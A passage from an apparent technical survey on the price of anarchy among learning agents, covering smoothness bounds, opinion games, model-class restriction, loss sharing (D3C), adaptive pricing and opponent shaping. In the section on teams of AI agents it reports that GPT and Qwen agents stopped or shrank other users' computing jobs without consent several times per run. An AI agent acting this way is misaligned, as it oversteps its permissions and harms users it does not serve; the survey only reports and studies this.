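Each loss in a convex game lies above its tangent, and Roughgarden and Schoppmann used this to obtain tighter bounds. They replaced each agent's loss after a full switch to yᵢ with a linear estimate based on the gradient at x. Chen, Chen and Lu (2016), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class*, state the resulting condition, called local smoothness, for agents with one variable each. In the notation used here, it is

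C(x) + ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x) for every x

At an equilibrium, the inner product is nonnegative, so C(x) is again at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(y). The new inequality is easier to satisfy than the original condition because, by convexity, its left side is never larger.

For the two learners with a = b = ½, the smoothness inequality holds with λ = 5/6 and μ = ¼. This gives a bound of (5/6)/(3/4) = 10/9, which equals the price of anarchy. When x₁ = x₂, the two sides of the inequality differ by (3/8)(s − 4/3)², so they are equal only at the equilibrium.

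In exchange for this accuracy, the theorem covers correlated equilibria but not all coarse correlated ones. The proof requires that agents do not gain, on average, from moving slightly towards yᵢ from wherever they are, whereas ordinary regret measures only the gain from switching completely to yᵢ.

Gradient descent with suitable step sizes still satisfies the bound in the long run, because its regret proof limits the sum of ⟨gₜ, xₜ − y⟩, and local smoothness requires a limit on that sum.

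The method applies naturally to splittable congestion games, in which each agent chooses how to divide its traffic among several routes. Roughgarden and Schoppmann's bounds are the best possible for large classes of delay functions in these games. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) uses a related condition, based on linear programming, to extend the bounds to coarse correlated equilibria.

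### Opinions in a social network

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, study a convex game in which people weigh their own beliefs against the opinions of their friends. Person i has a fixed internal opinion sᵢ and chooses an expressed opinion zᵢ, with loss

(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + the sum over friends j of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

A person's best response is a weighted average of their internal opinion and their friends' expressed opinions, so each step in a standard model of repeated averaging is a best response in this game.

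Suppose three people in a line have internal opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, and all weights equal 1. At equilibrium, they express 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the social cost is 3/8. At the social optimum, they express 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the social cost is 1/3. The two people at the ends compromise too little at equilibrium because they ignore the disagreement they cause the person in the middle.

If influence is mutual (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), the game has a convex potential P that counts each disagreement once, while the social cost C counts it twice, so P ≤ C ≤ 2P. Because the equilibrium minimises P, its social cost is at most twice the optimum.

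Bindel and colleagues improve this bound to 9/8, the ratio in the three-person example. They break the opinions into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. The ratio for each pattern is (κ + 1)(κ + 4)/(κ + 2)², where κ measures how much disagreement the pattern creates between friends. The maximum is 9/8, at κ = 2. Substituting κ = 2c into the ratio gives the earlier formula for two learners with a = b = c.

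When influence goes only one way, there is no such limit. Suppose n − 1 followers with internal opinion 0 listen to a leader with internal opinion 1, who listens to nobody. The leader expresses 1, the followers express ½, and the social cost is ½(n − 1). If the leader expressed 0 instead, the social cost would be 1, all of it the leader's. The leader has no reason to do this, because its loss does not depend on the followers.

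Chen and colleagues use local smoothness to bound the price of anarchy in intermediate cases. Their bound depends on the ratio of the influence each person has on others to the total influence on that person, including that of their own internal opinion. If this ratio is at most 1/(1 + ε) for everyone, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/ε. For example, it is at most 2 if nobody exerts more than half as much influence as they receive. In one family of networks, only a small share of people violate the condition, and only slightly, yet the price of anarchy grows with the logarithm of the population.

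### Large populations

One might expect the inefficiency to disappear when there are many agents and each has little influence. But an agent that barely affects any one other agent can still have a large total effect. Consider n learners with losses

ℓᵢ = ½(xᵢ − 1)² + (c/n)·xᵢ·(the sum of the other learners' variables)

As n grows, each learner's influence on any other shrinks like 1/n, but there are n − 1 others, so the externality at equilibrium tends to c/(1 + c) rather than zero. The price of anarchy tends to the same expression in c as before, which equals 9/8 when c = 1.

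Routing games behave similarly. In *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015) hold total traffic fixed and shrink the share each driver controls. The worst-case ratio then approaches its value for games in which each driver's share is negligible, which is 4/3 for affine delays. This is much better than 5/2, but some inefficiency remains.

How far a market equilibrium falls short of the social optimum can depend on whose losses count. In the earlier Cournot example, the price is 14 minus total output and each unit costs 2 to make. With n firms, equilibrium output is 12n/(n + 1). If only the firms count, competition makes the outcome worse, since ten firms earn about 11.9 together but could earn 36 by restricting output. If customers count too, the equilibrium loses only a fraction 1/(n + 1)² of the greatest possible benefit, which is less than 1% for ten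 firms. The money firms lose from a lower price cancels out in the combined total because their customers save the same amount.

*On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*, by Li, Zhang and Zhao (2016), identifies a broad class of games in which the equilibrium of a large population minimises a system-wide objective. Each agent has a convex private cost and also pays a price that increases with the population's average behaviour. The objective is the agents' private costs plus a convex cost for the system as a whole. It differs from the sum of the agents' losses because it includes the system's cost instead of their payments.

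Having many bidders does not by itself make an auction efficient either. Feldman and colleagues describe an auction of k identical units to k bidders who each want up to two, with every unit sold at the highest losing bid. In one equilibrium, all the bidders bid their true value for a first unit and zero for a second, so the price is zero. A bidder who tried to win a second unit would raise the price of both, which would cost more than the second unit is worth. However large k is, the total value is about 2.67k, and the maximum is 2.75k.

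If each bidder independently has a small chance of not turning up, the inefficiency disappears as the number of bidders, n, grows. Bidders cannot predict exactly which bid will set the price, and a single bid rarely changes it much. The shortfall in expected welfare is of order 1/√n, even when several kinds of good are sold at once and bidders want combinations of them.

### Efficiency that makes equilibria learnable

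Efficient equilibria can be hard to find. In a game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, every outcome is socially optimal, but with three or more players an equilibrium can still be hard to compute. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, show that computing an equilibrium is no longer hard if one can prove full efficiency by a smoothness argument.

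Suppose that λ/(1 − μ) = 1, so that λ = 1 − μ. Subtracting C(x) from both sides of the smoothness inequality shows that if each agent switched to yᵢ alone, their individual gains would add up to at least (1 − μ)(C(x) − C(y)). This is never negative. By convexity, the total gain is at most ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, so

⟨F(x), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for every x

This is the Minty property. It means that a step against the joint gradient never points away from y. Methods that look ahead, such as the optimistic gradient method, can then converge even if the game is not monotone, although plain gradient descent may still fail to converge.

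Anagnostides and Sandholm study games in which each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy. They prove that if the smoothness bound approaches full efficiency fast enough as the number of players grows, optimistic learning reaches a point where almost all players are close to a best response. A small and shrinking share might still gain a lot by changing strategy. In some common classes of large games, such as those made up of pairwise interactions, the result holds however slowly the bound approaches full efficiency.

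### Language models and Q-learners in traffic

Goodyear and colleagues tested whether language models fall into Braess's paradox. They had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choose routes for 40 rounds, with and without the bridge. They varied whether each agent received a full transcript or a summary of past rounds, whether it saw its payoffs or its regrets, and whether it saw everyone's choices or only its own. An agent's regret is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best route in that round.

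| Players | Average number on the bridge, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o: transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o: summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o: summary, regrets, own choices | 17.7 |
| Multiplicative weights, a low-regret algorithm | 13.9 |
| People, in an earlier laboratory experiment | 14.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 18 |

With the bridge, agents came closest to equilibrium when their summary gave regrets and only their own choices. This brought their costs close to the equilibrium cost of 360 per driver, so better individual decisions made the group worse off. Without the bridge, moving closer to equilibrium lowered the average cost because it spread traffic more evenly. Agents with full transcripts tended to react to the previous round and crowd onto the same route, much like gradient learners with too large a step size. The less busy route carried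 only about 15% of them on average, compared with about 40% for agents with summaries and 50% at equilibrium.

Carissimo and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in a similar network. Each learner estimates how good each route is and sometimes explores at random. If all the learners learn quickly from their own trips and slowly from information about other routes, traffic repeatedly jumps towards the social optimum and then drifts back to equilibrium, so the average travel time is lower than at equilibrium. But a designer can give its own learner an advantage by making it learn more slowly from its own trips and faster from information about other routes. When designers choose these settings independently, little or none of the benefit remains.

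### Teams of AI agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used more realistic tasks to compare a single coordinator that served all the users with a team in which each agent served one user. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. The users competed over a shared computing budget, places in a queue to merge code before a release, appointments at a full clinic, or a group order or booking.

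Teams whose agents could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. The table shows the results for two Claude models in the three environments with comparable scores. For computing and code, the score is the share of the maximum possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent cases in which the patient was booked in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

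| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages reached only 7% of the greatest possible value there and 2% in the computing environment. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

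These gaps don't measure the price of anarchy, because the coordinator often fell well short of the optimum and there is no evidence that the teams were at an equilibrium. The coordinator also had every user's request in one place, so the comparison mixes the effects of conflicting interests with those of missing information and poor execution.

Much of the agents' behaviour does not look like the selfish overuse in Braess's paradox. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores than other runs of the same scenario.

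The changes that helped also suggest that conflicting interests were only part of the problem. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, use relevant information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Each agent still served only its own patient, but success rose to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, well above what their coordinators achieved.

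In the group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the transaction was almost always sent the special request, but it received the message before acting in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged.

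## Why a larger model class can leave a learner worse off

When a learner trains on a fixed data distribution, a larger model class cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because all the old models are still available. In a game, the other agents adapt to what the learner plays, so extra options can lead to a worse equilibrium for the learner, just as adding a road can lengthen every driver's trip in Braess's paradox.

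In the two-learner example with a = b = ½, if learner 1's model class contains only x₁ = 1, learner 2's best response is ½ instead of 2/3.

| | Learner 1 can play anything in [−2, 2] | Learner 1 can play only 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1's loss | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| Learner 2's loss | 0.278 | 0.375 |
| Social cost | 0.556 | 0.625 |

Learner 1 gains because learner 2 responds to a higher x₁ by lowering x₂, but learner 2 loses more than learner 1 gains. The smaller class can also be an interval, such as [1, 2]. Learner 1's unrestricted best response to x₂ = ½ is ¾, so it plays the nearest permitted value, 1, and the equilibrium is the same.

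To find the best restriction, substitute learner 2's best response into learner 1's loss:

ℓ₁(x₁, 1 − ½x₁) = ¼(x₁ − 1)² + ¼

This is lowest at x₁ = 1. Fixing x₁ at any value between 2/3 and 4/3 gives learner 1 a lower loss than the original equilibrium.

### When a smaller class helps

Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove that such restrictions exist in a large class of games between a learner and one opponent. They assume that:

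- the game is strongly monotone, so it has only one equilibrium
- both losses are jointly convex in the two players' strategies and have Lipschitz gradients
- the learner's equilibrium strategy is in the interior of its model class
- the opponent's best response changes if the learner moves slightly away from equilibrium.

Suppose the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other joint strategy lowers the learner's loss without raising the opponent's. By the theorem, the learner then has a smaller model class whose equilibrium gives it a strictly lower loss.

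The proof follows the learner's loss as the opponent adapts. Let B₂(x₁) be the opponent's best response. If each player has one parameter, the slope of ℓ₁(x₁, B₂(x₁)) at the equilibrium is

∂ℓ₁/∂x₁ + B₂′(x₁)·∂ℓ₁/∂x₂

The first term is zero because the learner is already playing a best response. In the second term, B₂′ is non-zero by assumption. ∂ℓ₁/∂x₂ is also non-zero, because otherwise the whole gradient of ℓ₁ would be zero and, by joint convexity, no joint strategy could give the learner a lower loss than the equilibrium, yet one does. The second term is therefore non-zero, so a small move in the right direction lowers the learner's loss once the opponent has adapted. The learner then removes the models on the old equilibrium's side of the new point, which makes the new point its best remaining choice.

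The losses in the two-learner example are not jointly convex, so the theorem does not cover it, but the proof uses joint convexity only to show that ∂ℓ₁/∂x₂ is non-zero. In the example, this derivative is 1/3 at the equilibrium and B₂′ is −½, so the slope is −1/6 and the argument still works.

If the opponent has several parameters, the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that the opponent's response changes the learner's loss to first order. Suppose one of the opponent's parameters responds to the learner but does not affect the learner's loss, while another affects the learner's loss but does not respond. Then no restriction can help the learner, even if the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. The published proof does not cover this case, in which a non-zero matrix times a non-zero vector is zero.

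### When a larger class is safe

A larger class never hurts a learner that moves first, committing to a model before the opponent responds. Such a learner minimises ℓ₁(x₁, B₂(x₁)), and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. In two-player zero-sum games with convex-concave losses, by the minimax theorem, the learner's equilibrium loss is the same whether it moves first or both players move at once. A larger class therefore cannot hurt the learner in these games either, for example when a classifier trains against an adversary that tries to maximise its error.

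A larger model class can leave a learner worse off even when the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, although Handina and Mazumdar expect performance to improve with model size in that case. Let ℓ₁ = ½x₁² + x₂ and ℓ₂ = ½(x₂ − x₁)² + ½x₁². The equilibrium (0, 0) is Pareto optimal because learner 2's loss is zero there and positive everywhere else. But if learner 1's model class contains only −1, learner 2 also moves to −1, and learner 1's loss falls from 0 to −½.

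### Policies, features and regression models

Handina and Mazumdar construct a game with 50 states in a row, in which the learner earns more the further play gets. Both players choose between two actions in each state, but only the opponent's action determines whether play moves on. The learner always prefers action 0 and plays it with the highest probability its policy class allows. The opponent lets play move on only if that probability is below a threshold, which falls from state to state. A learner with unrestricted policies therefore gets stuck early, while one that must randomise evenly reaches the end.

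In the calculated example, the learner's payoff broadly rises as its policy class shrinks, but not steadily. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pattern is very irregular, so a learner that shrank its class a little at a time could stop too early. The payoffs were chosen to produce this effect, so the example doesn't indicate how common it is.

Another example concerns people who object to a classifier's use of certain features. If the classifier uses them, a share α of the data becomes random noise; otherwise everyone reports honestly. Suppose the noise has two equally likely labels, and the error on honest data is 5% with all the features and 10% without the disputed ones. Any classifier is wrong on half of the noise, so the error with all the features is 5% plus 45% of α. The smaller class, which excludes the disputed features, has lower error once α exceeds 1/9. A learner with the larger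 class could ignore those features, but while the data remained honest, it could lower its loss by using them again.

People can also act first, by changing the data on which the learner will train. In a regression example with two features, the true outcome is βᵀx, and everyone shifts their reported features by the same vector to raise their average prediction. The results depend on the model class:

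- A linear model shrinks its coefficients in response, which makes large shifts unprofitable. The best shift has length 1, and the learner's loss is 0.5‖β‖².
- If the model also includes the term exp(−‖x‖²), the best shift has length 3.4, and the learner's loss is about 0.78‖β‖².

The larger model is still better for any given shift. At a shift of length 3.4, the linear model's loss would be 0.92‖β‖². But the larger model leads to a shift that is worse for the learner. It also leaves the people worse off, because by the same formulas their average prediction falls from 0.5‖β‖ to about 0.23‖β‖.

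### Choosing a model class by trial

A learner that cannot predict how its opponent will respond can test several model classes. In Handina and Mazumdar's procedure, the players run noisy gradient descent for T steps with each class. The learner then uses a weighted average of the players' strategies to estimate its equilibrium loss for that class. It drops any class that is clearly worse than another, doubles T and repeats until one class is left.

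For n classes, they give a bound on the number of interactions that is proportional to n/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the difference in loss between the best class and the next best. This bound is too small. The proof shows that the squared distance to equilibrium falls as 1/T, then uses the same rate for the error in the learner's loss. But at equilibrium that loss usually has a non-zero slope in the opponent's strategy, so the error falls only as 1/√T, and the number of interactions needed grows as 1/Δ².

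*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) studies a similar choice among ready-made language models. Llama models do best in a Cournot duopoly but do not reach the top three in the game of chicken, and in a bidding game a Granite model with 3 billion parameters beats models with 24 to 70 billion. In every game, the best selection method is a simple bandit algorithm that uses only the result of each round. These models differ in training as well as size, so the results do not test the theorem, but they show that the largest model is not always the best choice. Opponents could also change models in response, which a simple bandit algorithm does not predict.

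### Knowing the response and keeping the commitment

A restriction helps only if it lasts. Once learner 2 settles at ½, learner 1 could lower its loss from 0.25 to 0.219 by moving from 1 to ¾. If learner 1 were free to make this move, learner 2 would adapt again and play would return to (2/3, 2/3). Learner 1 must therefore keep to the restriction every time it retrains, but learner 2 doesn't need to know about the restriction if it adapts to what learner 1 plays. A model class can serve as a commitment if it is hard to change. Handina and Mazumdar, in *Understanding Model Expressivity for Learning in Strategic Environments*, separate a design phase, in which the learner chooses its class, from a later phase of training, deployment and retraining.

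Choosing a restriction that helps learner 1 also requires knowing how learner 2 responds. Suppose that b is −½ instead of ½, so learner 2 raises x₂ when x₁ rises. The equilibrium is then (0.4, 1.2), and learner 1's loss is 0.42. Fixing x₁ at 1 would raise that loss to 0.75, whereas fixing x₁ at 1/3 would lower it slightly, to 0.417. Learner 1's loss function is the same in both games, so that function alone does not determine which restriction would help.

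However, it does not need to know learner 2's loss exactly. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an agent that tries to steer a low-regret opponent in a matrix game. The agent generally cannot distinguish between payoff matrices that give the opponent the same best responses, but this does not reduce its ability to steer.

The advantage can disappear if both learners restrict themselves. When a = b = ½ and both must play at least 1, both play exactly 1 and each has a loss of 0.5. If one learner restricts itself, the other does better to keep its full class, which gives it a loss of 0.375. Each learner therefore does best when it alone restricts itself, as in the game of chicken.

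According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), a leader that can commit to any strategy in a two-player matrix game can get at least as high a payoff as in its best correlated equilibrium. But a leader with a limited choice of commitments can do worse than one that can't commit at all. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader that publicly picks one set of actions from a menu before both players move. If the menu includes the leader's full set of actions, the leader gets at least its lowest equilibrium payoff from the game without commitment.

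Without that option, it can get less. In one of their duopolies, the leading firm would earn 0.124 without any commitment, but it must commit either to an output between 1/8 and 1/3 or to one outside that range. If it commits to an output outside the range, there is an equilibrium in which it produces 1/8 and earns about 0.02. If the firm expects that outcome, it commits to the range instead, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081. A developer that has to choose among a few fixed architectures could face the same problem.

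### Better models and worse results for users

Better models can also harm users when several providers compete. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that each choose a classifier to win as many users as possible. Each user picks at random among the providers whose predictions are right for them, and has a loss of 1 if every provider is wrong.

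Suppose there are three providers, and the correct label is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. If the providers know nothing else about the users, two of them predict 1 for everyone and the other predicts 0. The provider predicting 0 wins 40% of the market, but would win only a third if it also predicted 1. Every user can find a correct prediction, so their average loss is zero, although a single provider would be wrong 40% of the time.

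Now suppose better data divides the users into two equal groups. In one group 60% have label 0, and in the other 80% have label 1. A single provider's lowest possible error, called the Bayes risk, falls from 40% to 30%. In the first group, the providers still offer both labels. But in the second, a provider that predicted 0 would win only 20% of the users, so all three predict 1. The users in that group with label 0, who make up 10% of the population, no longer have a provider that predicts their label correctly.

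With m providers and two labels, some provider serves a group's minority if that minority makes up more than 1/m of the group, and none does if it makes up less. Better data can therefore raise users' average loss by shrinking some minorities below this threshold. Adding providers lowers the threshold, and with six providers the loss in this example would be zero again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested the effect on 50,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each representing a user. Between three and eight simulated providers trained linear classifiers on features from one of five pretrained networks. With ten labels, users had a lower loss when the providers used ResNet18 than when they used VGG16, whatever the number of providers, even though ResNet18's Bayes risk was substantially higher. With two labels, the older AlexNet gave users a lower loss than ResNet50 when there were five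 or eight providers, but a higher loss when there were three or four.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, found the same effect in data on whether criminal defendants were arrested again. When two competing providers used only two features, every user could find a correct prediction, but only 84% could when the providers used all the features. With all the features, adding competitors raised this share from about 85% with two providers to 95% with three and 100% with five.

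Each provider in these experiments gave more weight to users whom few rivals served correctly. In one market with three providers, the provider with the largest share, 36%, was right about fewer than half of all users, because it had specialised in a group that the others served badly. With two providers, the one that moved last usually won the larger share. The first provider had responded to its rival's current model without anticipating the reply, so this result is consistent with commitment being valuable.

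Both models assume that users can tell, at least roughly, which provider is right for them. This is plausible for music recommendations, but much less so for medical diagnoses. If one provider always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0, every user counts as well served in both models, although neither provider gives users any information.

The mechanism operates in the market for language models only if competition makes rival models alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For example, two forecasters who independently give every event a 50% chance have perfectly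 correlated errors. Shared training data could also explain the correlations, even if competition has no effect.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find a more mixed pattern in data from the leaderboard LM Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter. Developers improve most in the categories where they lag, which makes their models more alike, but developers keep advantages in particular categories, and usage has become more diverse. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reviews theoretical work by Raghavan (2024) in which competing generative models also tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this.

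Greater diversity does not always help a group, however. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource. When fewer than about half of them could use it at once, a varied group that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple, identical agents did. When there was more room, the varied group almost never overloaded it. But the simple agents had an advantage under scarcity, because Johnson matched their probability of using the resource to its capacity, which the other agents did not know.

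## Changing the losses to improve the equilibrium

A learner that restricts its own model class still ignores its effect on the others, and may only shift losses to them. Agents or their designers can instead change what each agent minimises, either by sharing losses or by charging agents for the harm they cause. They can also leave the losses unchanged and have each agent consider how its strategy affects the others' learning.

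### Sharing losses

Suppose each of the two learners minimises (1 − w) times its own loss plus w times the other's. With a = b = ½, learner 1's gradient becomes (1 − w)(x₁ − 1) + ½x₂, and the symmetric equilibrium is

x₁ = x₂ = (1 − w)/(1.5 − w)

| w | x₁ = x₂ | Social cost | Smallest eigenvalue of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.556 | ½ |
| ¼ | 0.6 | 0.52 | ¼ |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

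A quarter share removes nearly two-thirds of the inefficiency. Full sharing (w = ½) removes all of it, but the equilibrium is no longer unique. Both learners then minimise half the social cost, so every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium, including (1, 0), where learner 2 bears the whole loss.

Sharing losses can also make the game non-convex. In the Kelly auction, each bidder's loss is concave in its rivals' bids, so adding a rival's loss to a bidder's own reduces the curvature of that bidder's loss in its own bid and can make it negative.

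Each learner also depends on the other to keep sharing. If learner 1 shares fully while learner 2 stays selfish, play settles at (0, 1). The social cost is optimal, but learner 1's loss rises from the original 0.278 to 0.5, while learner 2's is zero. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When they rewarded one player with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium moved to that player cooperating and the other defecting.

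Finally, agents need to know how their actions affect the others. *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Nguyen, White and Nguyen, 2023) studies full sharing in finite coordination games. In every round, each agent tells every other agent what payoff it would expect from each action that other agent might take. Inferior equilibria can remain even when everyone maximises the total payoff, so the agents also explore at random, less often over time, and stay with any actions that match the best total found so far.

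### Learning how much to share

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents work out the shares while they train. The shares form a matrix A whose rows contain non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Agent i controls row i, which divides its own loss among all the agents. It then minimises the shares assigned to it:

mᵢ = A₁ᵢℓ₁ + … + Aₙᵢℓₙ

Because each row sums to 1, this mixing redistributes the total loss without changing it. In the experiments, each agent usually starts by keeping 99% of its own loss. If an agent later assigns more of its loss to agent j, agent j has a reason to reduce that loss. Agents that join the scheme must accept whatever shares the others assign to them.

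To decide when to change the shares, D3C estimates the price of anarchy locally. It considers only the joint strategies along the next gradient step, and compares the worst equilibrium on that short line with the lowest total loss on it. Gemp and colleagues use the smoothness inequality to bound this ratio. For positive losses with Lipschitz gradients and a small step Δt, the ratio is at most the largest value, over all agents, of

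1 + Δt·max(0, (dmᵢ/dt + ‖∇ᵢmᵢ‖²/μ̄)/mᵢ)

up to an error of order Δt². Here μ̄ is a chosen upper bound on the μ in the smoothness inequality. With μ̄ = 1, the formula has a simple meaning. Agent i's own gradient step changes mᵢ at the rate −‖∇ᵢmᵢ‖², which cancels the second term. What remains is the rate at which the other agents' steps raise mᵢ, so the bound exceeds 1 only if their learning is hurting some agent.

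Each agent follows a simplified version of this rule. It keeps its row of A unchanged while its mixed loss is falling and adjusts the row when the loss rises. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The exact rule requires an agent to differentiate through the other agents' losses. In reinforcement learning, where this is impractical, each agent makes a small random change to its row, keeps it for a random number of training steps, and moves the row the other way if its results got worse. The agents then need to share only their rewards. However, the rule does not prevent an agent from exaggerating its losses so that others do more to reduce them.

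Gemp and colleagues first tested D3C on a network with Braess's paradox. Four drivers each take 65 minutes, but adding a shortcut raises the equilibrium time to 80 minutes. Plain gradient descent reaches that equilibrium, where the commute is 80/65 times the optimum, while D3C's average ratio is close to 1. D3C also shortened the average commute in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

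Their ten-player prisoner's dilemma is a convex game. Each player chooses a number for every other player, with 0 for defection and higher numbers for cooperation. Player i's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the 90 numbers and their targets, which are 1 for the numbers others choose for player i and 0 for the rest. At equilibrium every number is 0 and each player's loss is 9. The total loss is lowest when every number is 1/10, which gives each player a loss of 8.1. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/9, and D3C reduces it to 1.

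In three reinforcement-learning tasks, D3C raised the total reward above that of selfish learners:

- *Trust-Your-Brother.* A predator chases two prey around a table, and one prey can escape only if the other moves out of its way. D3C approaches the highest possible total.
- *Coins.* Two agents collect coins of two colours. Each coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. D3C comes close to the cooperative total, although its agents sometimes return to defecting for a while.
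- *Cleanup.* Five agents eat apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents trained directly on the total reward split into three that eat and two that only clean. D3C agents take turns, and all of them earn something.

### Charging for harm

A charge of p per unit adds p·xᵢ to learner i's loss. With a = b = ½, a charge of 0.25 changes learner 1's best response from 1 − ½x₂ to 0.75 − ½x₂, and likewise for learner 2, so the equilibrium moves to (½, ½). This charge equals the harm that an extra unit of one learner's variable does to the other at the social optimum. That harm is 1/3 at the original equilibrium, but a charge of 1/3 would move the learners past the optimum, to (4/9, 4/9).

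The charge is linear in xᵢ, so it does not change the Jacobian. Unlike loss sharing, it leaves the game as convex and as strongly monotone as before, so gradient descent converges just as quickly.

The charge alone leaves each learner worse off, because paying 0.125 raises its total loss from 0.278 to 0.375. The learners gain only if they get the money back, and a learner's refund must not depend on its own strategy, because that would weaken the incentive. For example, each learner could receive the other's payment, which would reduce its total loss to 0.25.

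### Setting prices while the agents learn

A designer who doesn't know the social optimum cannot calculate these charges in advance. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, adjust them during learning:

p ← (1 − β)p + β·e(x)

where eᵢ(x) is agent i's externality at the current joint strategy. If the prices stop changing, p equals e(x), so the gradient that agent i follows, including its charge, is ∇ᵢℓᵢ + eᵢ = ∇ᵢC. The equilibrium condition is then the condition for minimising the social cost C. If C is convex, the agents are at a social optimum.

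The prices must change much more slowly than the strategies, so that the agents stay close to the equilibrium for the current prices. If that equilibrium is in the interior, then F(x) + p = 0, so the price change e(x) − p equals ∇C(x). Each price therefore rises as long as increasing that agent's variable would raise the social cost.

For example, when a = 3 and b = −3, the prices spiral towards −3 for learner 1 and 3 for learner 2. Learner 1's negative price is a subsidy, since raising x₁ helps learner 2. Learner 2 pays because raising x₂ hurts learner 1. Play moves from (−0.2, 0.4) to the social optimum, (1, 1).

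Maheshwari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one set of final prices if the strategy sets are compact, the social cost is strictly convex, and each set of prices gives a unique equilibrium that changes at a bounded rate. With a = b = ½, the social cost is convex but not strictly convex. If learner 1's price starts 0.1 above learner 2's, this difference never disappears, and the learners settle at (0.4, 0.6) instead of (½, ½).

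Convergence to the final prices needs a separate proof for each type of game. For games where each agent responds to a weighted sum of its neighbours' strategies, Maheshwari and colleagues give conditions under which the prices converge from any starting point. For routing games, they prove that tolls converge if they start close enough to the right values.

To set the prices, the designer must know the slopes of the social cost and of each agent's own loss at the current joint strategy, but not how the agents learn. If each household's private cost depends only on its own energy use, the designer needs to know only the slope of the public cost. For road tolls, the designer needs to know only how travel time on each road depends on traffic. More common schemes follow the gradient of the equilibrium social cost with respect to the prices, so the designer must also estimate how the equilibrium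 responds to prices. Maheshwari and colleagues give a routing game with two roads in which almost every resting point of such a scheme is inefficient.

All these results assume that agents respond to the current prices without trying to influence future ones. An agent that understood the price rule could change its strategy now to get a better price later.

### Anticipating the others' learning

Under LOLA, which backfired in an earlier example, each agent tries to steer its opponent's next step. Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to take a plain gradient step of size η. Agent 1 then minimises its loss after that step, which is approximately

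ℓ₁(x₁, x₂ − η∇₂ℓ₂) ≈ ℓ₁ − η⟨∇₂ℓ₁, ∇₂ℓ₂⟩

As Letcher and colleagues show, differentiating this in x₁ gives two extra terms. If each agent has one variable, and ∂₁₂ means the derivative in both variables, the gradient that agent 1 follows is

∂₁ℓ₁ − η·∂₁₂ℓ₁·∂₂ℓ₂ − η·∂₁₂ℓ₂·∂₂ℓ₁

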